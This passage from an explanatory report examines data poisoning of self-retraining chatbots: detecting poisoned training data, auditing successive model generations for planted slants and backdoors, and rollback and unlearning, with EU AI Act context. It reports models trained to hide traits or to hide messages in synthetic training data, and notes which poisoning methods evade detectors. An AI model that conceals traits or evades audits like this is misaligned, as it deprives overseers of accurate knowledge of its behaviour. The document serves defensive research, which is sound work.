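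The loss can be slower when a model has a real document to work from. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a language model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. Models trained on the rephrased notes still predicted whether patients would return to hospital about as well, but gradually became worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail. The rephrasing model was never retrained, so this was repeated copying and not a full self-retraining loop.

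Neither of these multi-round experiments had an attacker, and Alber and colleagues' attack covered only one round, so the effect of repeated retraining on a planted medical claim can only be inferred. A false claim about a rare drug might disappear as the fractures and nodules did, but correct information about the drug could disappear too. If the fresh data added each round were still poisoned, the false claim could then return, with fewer correct statements in the training data to counter it.

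## Detecting poison in the training data

A company that retrains its chatbot every month can search the new training data for poison before using it. It rarely knows what an attacker has planted, so it has to look for signs of tampering, such as text that doesn't fit its surroundings, examples that differ from the rest, subjects that occur together too often, or a doubtful source. Each sign reveals only some attacks.

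### Text that doesn't fit its surroundings

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

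A remark about Donald Trump in the middle of a travel plan should make perplexity jump, because nothing before it makes those words likely. Liang and colleagues built a detector for such spikes. It averages perplexity over a short window of tokens, moves the window along the text, and flags the example if any window's average exceeds a fixed threshold.

With a window of three tokens, the detector caught 87.2% of the examples in which the researchers had inserted a claim at a random point. It also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. The detector caught only 29.2% of the poisoned examples when the researchers had chosen the position more carefully and fitted the wording to the surrounding text.

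The researchers also report that 86.5% of the flags for random insertion were correct. That figure implies that half of the test examples were poisoned, which would be very unusual in practice. The next table applies the same error rates to 100,000 training examples, 2% of them poisoned.

| How the claim was inserted | Share caught | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Flags that are correct |
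|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random point | 87.2% | 1,744 | 13,328 | 12% |
| At a chosen point | 45.6% | 912 | 13,328 | 6% |
| At a chosen point, with fitted wording | 29.2% | 584 | 13,328 | 4% |

Flagging examples at random would be correct 2% of the time, so the detector is about twice as good as chance against fitted text. A window of seven tokens lowers the false positive rate to 4.8%, but the detector then catches 40.8% of the random insertions and 11.6% of the fitted ones.

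A company might still delete everything the detector flags, since it can easily generate more answers. This would reduce the poisoned share from 2% to 0.3% for random insertions, but only to 1.6% for fitted text.

Filtering the model's output after it has learned to insert the remark about Trump would achieve less. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on random insertions put the remark into 65% of its answers. If the detector worked equally well on those answers, about 22% of those it let through would still contain the remark, eleven times the original share. The researchers tested the detector only on the planted examples, so its performance on a model's own output is unknown.

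Removing surprising words instead of whole examples has also worked poorly in tests. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, ONION, on Llama 2 models with backdoors. The attack still succeeded more than half the time in 12 of 16 settings. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing instead of an odd word, it succeeded at least 92% of the time. ONION also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

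Perplexity can reveal gibberish and clumsy insertions because it jumps suddenly where they appear. A well-written web page about a bribe that never took place causes no such jump, so this method would probably miss it.

### Examples that differ from the rest

Outlier filters assume that each poisoned example is unusual. They represent every example as a list of numbers, often taken from a language model, and flag the examples that lie far from the others. An isolation forest, for instance, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. Draganov and colleagues tested this method and 10 other defences against their hidden preferences, and the attack survived all of them. Every example in their datasets was poisoned unless they stated otherwise, which made the test hard for filters that look for a small, unusual minority.

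Spectral signatures look for a direction in which the poisoned examples stand out together. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations, the internal values it computes for each example. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$, $\bar a$ is their average, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most, the example's score is

$$s_i=\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

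The defender treats the examples with the highest scores as poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested this method on three small language models that write code. The attack replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job, and it used no trigger. In the best case, with 20% of the training data poisoned, the method caught a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples it flagged were clean.

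Activation clustering uses the same internal values but sorts the examples into two groups, on the assumption that the model processes poisoned examples differently. The usual algorithm always returns two groups, even if all the data is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a paper on medical images, therefore flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the examples. The paper notes that this doesn't eliminate false alarms. In Improta's tests, results on clean data depended heavily on which clustering method and model she used.

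The following table shows her results. A perfect method would have an F1 score of 1.

| Method | Best F1 score | Clean data wrongly flagged when nothing was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1% to 61% |
| Scanning the code for known flaws | 0.70 | 8% |

Scanning for known flaws worked best because it examined what the code does instead of how unusual it looks. Even so, the scanner caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples in a set of 1,200 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. The closest equivalent for health claims is the knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used to check a model's answers. It also raised many false alarms.

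Detection can work much better against a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response. Zhao and colleagues examined each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. Their method splits the gradient into its 16 strongest directions. If $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the total strength, the score is

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

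The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor example spreads its gradient over more directions because the model has to learn the link between trigger and response as well as the ordinary task. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, their method caught every poisoned example in all 16 settings. On three of the four datasets, about 95% or more of the examples it flagged were actually poisoned, but on the fourth only 54% to 58% were.

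The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so one processor could check 5 million answers in roughly one to three days. A company could run that check every month. However, every poisoned example in these tests ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A false claim about a politician can be worded in many ways, and a slanted tone needs no fixed wording, so the method may not achieve the same perfect detection rate on harmful associations.

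Clustering is also less reliable when a model retrains on its own output, because poisoned answers can become the majority. Zhao and colleagues found that when more than half of the data was poisoned, the F1 scores of two clustering methods fell to 50% or less. Liang and colleagues' embedded text reached up to 88% of a model's answers after one round. At that level, a filter that assumes the smaller group is poisoned would discard the clean answers and keep the poisoned ones.

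Associative poisoning avoids these methods because no single example needs to be odd. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the attacker raised the number that mention both the politician and corruption from 40 to 90. The 50 new articles can be as accurate and well written as the original 40, and a model would process both sets in much the same way. Mohus and colleagues therefore expect outlier filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering to fail, although they did not test these defenses against their attack.

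### Pairs that occur together too often

Detecting associative poisoning requires counting features in pairs, and 1,000 labelled features form 499,500 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the work. Mohus and colleagues say that the work grows exponentially with the number of features, but their own formula for pairs gives this quadratic growth. The work does grow exponentially with the number of features combined at once. The same 1,000 features form more than 166 million groups of three, and an attacker could in principle manipulate those too.

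A defender seldom has a clean copy of the dataset for comparison, so Mohus and colleagues propose a two-stage screen. The first stage measures how strongly each pair of labelled features is associated, for example by mutual information, and flags the most extreme pairs. The second makes the features in each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, changing labels or running the attack in reverse. They did not test the screen, but they discuss three limits.

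The screen works only for features somebody has labelled. If a developer has labels for politicians' names and for crime but none for "sounds evasive", the screen would miss an attack that pairs a politician with evasive-sounding quotations.

Making many pairs independent can also require deleting a lot of data. In the 1,000-document example, a defender who only deletes articles that mention both the politician and corruption would have to remove about 72 of the 90, although the attacker added only 50. The other 22 or so would be honest reporting. Repeating this for thousands of pairs could leave a much smaller and less informative dataset.

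The hardest problem is that many strong associations are genuine, such as the one between a politician and his party. If the screen flags the most extreme 1% of pairs, someone has to review about 5,000 of them. At five minutes each, the review would take roughly ten weeks of full-time work, which is too slow for a company that retrains every month.

Mutual information can miss poisoning that targets obscure people. In the earlier example of a million documents, the attacker made all 200 articles about a politician mention corruption, up from about 4. Mutual information is still only about 0.0008, roughly a fiftieth of its value in the 1,000-document example, because the politician appears in so few documents. A screen that ranks pairs by mutual information could place this one far below thousands of harmless pairs. The share of his articles that mention corruption is a better guide here too.

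Mohus and colleagues also suggest using a small trusted dataset or asking experts to check the most suspicious pairs. In a self-retraining loop, the answers kept in earlier months could serve as a rough reference, although a real scandal would also change which subjects occur together.

### Where an example came from

A provenance record lists where a training example came from and what has happened to it since. When a model retrains on its own output, the company produces much of the training data, so it can record which generation of the model produced each answer, what the user asked, and which accounts rated it.

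These records can reveal attacks that leave no trace in the text. If dishonest users vote for answers that mention a bribe, the answers may look like any others, but the records might show that the same few hundred accounts cast most of the votes. However, filtering out such votes can also remove genuine minority preferences. A record of a trustworthy source also doesn't guarantee that the content is true, since someone could alter a Wikipedia page shortly before the developer copies it.

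A developer can use a classifier to estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text of unknown origin. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes resampling the training data according to such estimates, to reduce the damage from repeated training on synthetic text. This could protect a developer from an accidental loop. But the classifier is a poor test for poison, because knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text doesn't show whether it is true. It is also little use within the chatbot company's own loop, where a model wrote every answer.

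Watermarks are a more direct way to recognize a particular model's text. One common design uses a secret key to select half of the vocabulary at each step and makes the selected tokens slightly more likely. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 selected ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}\approx7.1$. If a text contains 130, the excess is

$$\frac{130-100}{7.1}\approx4.2$$

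standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in 10,000. A company with the key could therefore find its own chatbot's answers in text collected from the web and leave them out of the next training set.

A watermark does not help against an attacker who writes by hand or uses a model without one, and heavy rewording can weaken it. It also cannot separate good answers from bad ones, because a poisoned chatbot puts the same watermark on slander as on harmless answers.

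### Tracing an answer back to its training examples

If someone notices that the chatbot has accused a politician of taking a bribe, the company can try to find the training examples responsible. Influence functions, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were added or removed, without training the model again. In simplified form, the influence of training example $z$ on an answer is

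$$I(z)\approx g_{\text{answer}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients for the training example and the answer, and $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A large positive value means training on the example probably made the answer more likely.

Calculating $H$ for a large language model takes an enormous amount of computation, so newer methods approximate it or leave it out. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, leave it out and compare compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of the network. They processed all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a dataset of this size.

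Accuracy is a bigger problem. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%.

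At these accuracies, a reviewer would have to check many clean examples to find the poisoned ones. If 2,000 of 100,000 examples were poisoned and the method separated them from the clean ones as well as it did for Mistral, an average poisoned example would have about 13,200 clean ones ranked above it. At the accuracy for Qwen, it would have about 38,800.

Deleting the highest-ranked examples can still help a company that doesn't know which of them did the damage. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of the public dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. An attack that tries to make models comply with harmful requests had a success rate up to 22% lower on models trained on the rest. The filter also outperformed a language model that judged the examples by reading them. Most of the researchers work at DatologyAI, a company whose business is selecting training data,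 so an independent replication would be valuable.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that aims to explain an answer more specifically, by highlighting the words in a training example that contributed to it. The researchers planted simple false facts, such as one that replaced Canada with Korea, and the poisoned models repeated them in 78% to 87% of tests. These planted facts are closer to an invented bribe than insecure code is. A reviewer could also check a highlighted sentence much faster than a whole article.

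Tracing usually must start from a known bad answer, so it cannot reveal an association nobody has noticed. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does not need a known bad answer, but it covers only small models that summarize text. It looks for training examples with an unusually large influence on 1,000 clean documents, assuming that poison must have a disproportionate effect to last. That assumption is doubtful for associative poisoning, where many articles each contribute a little.

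Different tracing methods can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about where a behaviour came from. In a political dispute, a company might prefer a method that traces the behaviour to an outside website, while its critics might prefer one that traces it to the company's own data. Agreement between several methods would be more convincing than a result from one.

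### When the data never mentions the association

A model can pass on a preference through numbers or everyday answers that never refer to it, so a reviewer who reads every example may find nothing to remove. Draganov and colleagues tested a defence that had far more information than a real company would have. They told a language model which preference the data carried, how the attack worked and which model had written the answers, then asked it to remove suspicious ones. In another test, a model reworded every answer. Neither defence consistently stopped the preference from reaching the model trained on the answers, although the strongest defences did stop two other published attacks.

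A classifier was trained on labelled samples to tell whether an answer was clean or had one of four hidden preferences. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding every answer it did not label as clean also failed to stop the attack.

In a self-retraining loop, there may be no clean part of the data to keep, because the chatbot with the hidden slant wrote every answer. Replacing suspicious answers with new ones from the same chatbot would not help. The preference survived even when Draganov and colleagues filtered their poisoned data by comparing its word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset, which a company would rarely have.

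Gradient methods are more promising here because they measure an example's effect on the model instead of examining its text. The insecure code in Reddy and colleagues' test did not mention the harmful subjects either, yet its gradients were related to the harmful answers. But the researchers already had those answers when they began, whereas a company looking for a hidden slant would first have to suspect which politician it concerned.

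## Checking the model between generations and recovering from poisoning

If poison gets past a company's data filters, the company can still look for its effects in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues found that hidden preferences survived every data filter they tried, and they recommend auditing models after training and examining their internal workings. A self-retraining loop makes one kind of audit easy, because every new generation has predecessors to compare it with.

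### Comparing each generation with two earlier ones

The company can write a fixed set of questions about the politician, ask every new generation the same questions and count the hostile answers. It should then compare that count with the counts for generation 0 and for the version it is about to replace.

Suppose 10% of generation 0's answers are hostile and the share rises by one percentage point per generation. Each comparison with the previous generation shows a difference that could easily be due to chance. By generation 10 the share is 20%, but only a comparison with generation 0 shows the full ten-point rise.

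Comparing only with generation 0 can also fail. If the hostile share fell slowly from 10% to 5% over seven generations and jumped back to 10% in the eighth, generation 8 would look just like generation 0. Comparing it with generation 7 would reveal the jump, and the company would know to search the latest month's training data first.

Neither comparison helps if generation 0 learned the slant from planted web pages, because every version may then share it. The company needs an outside reference, such as its model's answers about a similar politician from another party. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a set of questions the company could adapt. The set pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks the model to argue for and against each. Pairs also help to distinguish a slant from a general change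 in tone, since a model that has become harsher about everyone will be harsher about both politicians.

Everything else about the test has to stay the same, including the system prompt and the way the company rates answers. If the company uses its own chatbot as the rater and retrains that chatbot every month, the rater may drift along with the answers. The company should also turn off live search, or answers that changed because of a news story could look like a change in the model.

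*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a similar check, which measures how far a model's answers are from a safe baseline's and repeats fixed verification questions. The test covered 40 answers from one model with a backdoor, half of them with the trigger present, so it provides little evidence about slow drift.

### How many answers the comparison needs

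Two versions will rarely give exactly the same number of hostile answers, even if nothing has changed. The number of answers needed from each version depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. If the true shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$, a standard approximation is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

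The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.468+0.84\times0.466)^2}{0.05^2}\approx685$$

| Rise in hostile answers | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | About 14,700 |
| 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | About 685 |
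| 10% to 20% | About 200 |

With 685 answers, the company has only about a 9% chance of noticing a rise of one percentage point from one generation to the next, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. If it compares each generation with generation 0 instead, the same number of answers gives it an 80% chance of noticing the rise by generation 5, when the gap has reached five points. A few dozen answers would be enough to detect even the weakest of the attacks on Joe Biden, which made about a quarter of the answers negative.

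The formula assumes the answers are independent. Asking each of 20 questions 34 times produces 680 answers, but they only show whether the model has changed on those 20 questions. Asking many differently worded questions is better than repeating a few.

Testing more topics also produces more false alarms. A company that tests 1,000 topics at the 5% level can expect about 50 false alarms per generation if nothing has changed, and about 100 if it makes both comparisons. It could use a stricter threshold of 0.005% per topic, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 tests below 5%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would then take about 2,100 answers per topic, or 2.1 million in all.

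A method that takes less compute is to test the 50 flagged topics again with fresh answers from both versions, which would leave two or three false alarms. However, a real rise from 10% to 15% would have to be detected in both tests, and the chance of that is $0.8\times0.8=64\%$.

### Finding changes without knowing what to ask

A fixed list of questions can't reveal a slant against someone the questions don't mention, such as an obscure councillor. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard tests can also miss unexpected changes between versions of a model. They compared automatic ways of finding such changes, and found that having a language model describe how the two versions' answers differ worked about as well as a method that analyses the models' internal features.

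*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. An AI agent used the results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning.

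The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. It did not need to find a trigger to do this. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, and one had learned from number sequences to prefer cats. The agent discovered this preference without asking the model any questions, so the method can reveal a hidden association that no reader would find in the training data.

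The 91% overstates what the agent found, though, because for false facts it only had to name the subject. It could succeed by saying that a model had learned about baking, without identifying the false advice. The agent earned one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models.

The method also depends on unusually narrow fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject of the false facts. A false claim about a politician might appear in 1% or less of a chatbot's training data, so this method would probably miss it.

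Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that copes better with mixed data. It uses the score, or logit, that a model gives to each possible next token. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the program calculates this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then lists the tokens it recorded most often. If a chatbot has learned to connect a politician with bribery, the scores of words such as "bribe" might rise even in texts about other subjects.

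The researchers tried this on a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to conceal them. The listed tokens pointed to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. Spanish texts produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. A company worried about slander could therefore run the comparison on political news.

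A word on the list is only a clue. If "chocolate" appears, it's still unclear what the model has learned about chocolate. The mixed-data tests used at most two ordinary documents for each one that taught the planted content. Like Minder and colleagues' experiments, they covered one round of fine-tuning rather than repeated retraining.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors by trying to reconstruct their unknown triggers. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples that planted them, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches the fragments for possible triggers. It ranks these partly by whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The search is easier because an approximate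 version of the trigger often activates the backdoor too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

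These tests covered only triggered backdoors. The bribery claim has no secret phrase to reconstruct, because it appears whenever someone asks about the politician.

Linear probes, which use a simple formula to turn a model's activations into a single score, have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes detected backdoors even though the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In controlled tests, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. It may also miss slander entirely if the model processes a false claim like any other fact it has learned.

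Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a method that comes closer to detecting associations. They trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's usual behaviour but not its behaviour on subjects missing from those prompts, so the copy's activations differ most from the suspect model's where the suspect model does something unusual. In a retraining loop, generation 0 could serve as the clean model if the company trusts it.

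The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the top ten from 0 to 1, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02 or less. Eight backdoors scored from about 0.3 to 0.8. One of the lower scores, 0.32, was for a model that favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Political censorship in Qwen2.5, which the topic itself triggers, scored 0.49 on one of two measures.

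The researchers say they built the prompts without knowing the triggers, but they added some groups of prompts by hand on subjects close to the triggers, which may have made detection easier. The method should work better for an obscure councillor than for a president, because ordinary prompts that mention the president would teach the copy the same slant.

Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned training data that a model has memorized. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for this in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of it, so a clean result from the scanner doesn't rule out a backdoor.

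### Audits for a hidden trait

In an audit, an investigator questions a model without knowing what is wrong with it and forms a hypothesis. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise many times.

Researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, and then trained them not to admit having the trait. Some traits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or scepticism about laws that regulate AI, are political and need no secret trigger. An auditing agent questioned each model, sometimes with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its trait. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

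| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that made the model's answers more "honest" | 22.3% |
| Chat and automatically written beginnings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool had the model continue ordinary text instead of responding as an assistant. It worked mainly because another model wrote many different openings. When the auditing agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of those audits it never used the tool.

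How the models had learned their traits mattered as much as the tool. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned from documents describing the trait. When they had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training in concealment, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%. A slant that arrives through retraining may therefore be harder to find than one from planted web pages, because a chatbot's own answers resemble the sample conversations, while planted pages resemble the documents. However, a model that inherited a slant by accident would not have been trained to conceal it.

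All 56 models had a planted trait, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would suspect a clean model. A company that receives ten guesses would also have to find out which, if any, is correct.

One of the 14 traits is hiding messages in output only when a request appears to be for synthetic training data. A monthly test that uses ordinary users' questions would miss this, so the company should also test the model under the conditions in which it generates training examples.

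Loyalty to a particular person or organization is even closer to a political slant. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits which only question the model could miss such loyalty, but monitoring the training data identified poisoned examples.

### Returning to a clean version

Once a company has confirmed that its chatbot slanders the politician, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company now knows what to ask, so it can test every saved version to find the last one that seems normal. If the slant grew slowly, that version may already be slightly affected, and it would be safer to go back a few more generations.

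Restoring old weights doesn't clean the training data. Suppose the company adds 100,000 of the newest version's answers to its training data every month, and dishonest voters first corrupt the selection of generation 3's answers. Generation 4 learns from that selection, and the company discovers the slander in generation 8. The last clean version is generation 3, because its training data came from generations 0 to 2.

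| Answers written by | Number | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generations 0 to 2 | 300,000 | Keep them |
| Generation 3 | 100,000 | Choose again from its unselected answers |
| Generations 4 to 8 | 500,000 | Discard them |

If the company restores generation 3 but trains it on all 900,000 answers, the slander may return. To separate the poisoned answers from the good ones, the company needs a record of which generation wrote each answer and how it was selected. Without that record, it must either keep the poisoned answers or throw away 300,000 good ones.

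Deleting only the answers that name the politician may not be enough, because the model could still pick up the slant from the remaining answers through subliminal learning. Nobody appears to have tested a rollback in a self-retraining loop.

Retraining from scratch has the same weakness. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that it is the standard remedy when a company must delete private data, because the company knows exactly which data to remove. After poisoning, the company may have found only some of the harmful examples, and the rest can plant the behaviour again. Even a small number of missed examples could matter, since 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor.

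### What unlearning leaves behind

Full retraining also takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of particular data on a trained model with less computation, ideally leaving a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how an attacker can poison the data to make unlearning much slower, so that the company loses the time it hoped to save.

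Existing unlearning methods often fail to remove behaviour planted by poisoning, even under favourable conditions. *Position* (2026) reports experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) that found this across several kinds of attack and model. Every example to be forgotten in these experiments was poisoned. A real company would seldom have such a complete and accurate list of poisoned examples.

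Poison is difficult to unlearn because it affects more than the model's memory of the text. After unlearning, a chatbot might no longer repeat a planted article about the bribe but still describe the politician as corrupt. The company should therefore repeat its full set of questions after any repair, including those that don't mention bribery.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably repair a poisoned model either. Microsoft cites earlier research by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues add that training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour can make it better at hiding the trigger. The model could then pass the company's tests while the backdoor remained.

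More specialized repairs have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training to make hidden behaviour easier to remove. It improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but this has been shown only in the models tested.

Developers can also try to suppress the internal features responsible for a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that almost perfectly identified prompts containing a trigger for switching languages. These features did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing some others could stop it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) located features that caused planted behaviour in ten fine-tuned models and used them to reduce it. This result is more relevant to harmful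 associations than the language-switching one because the test models included some with false facts and subliminally learned preferences.

A repaired model could relearn the association in the next round of training from answers that its poisoned predecessors wrote, so the company needs to clean the data even if unlearning seems to have worked. Nobody appears to have measured how often a removed association returns.

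### The EU AI Act

According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires careful data governance, including checks on where data came from and how it was collected. Recording which generation produced each training example would help a company meet the Article 10 requirement.

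Neither duty applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. A diagnostic model in a medical device could belong to the second group. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it sometimes answers questions about politicians or vaccines, so these two articles may never apply to the company in the example.
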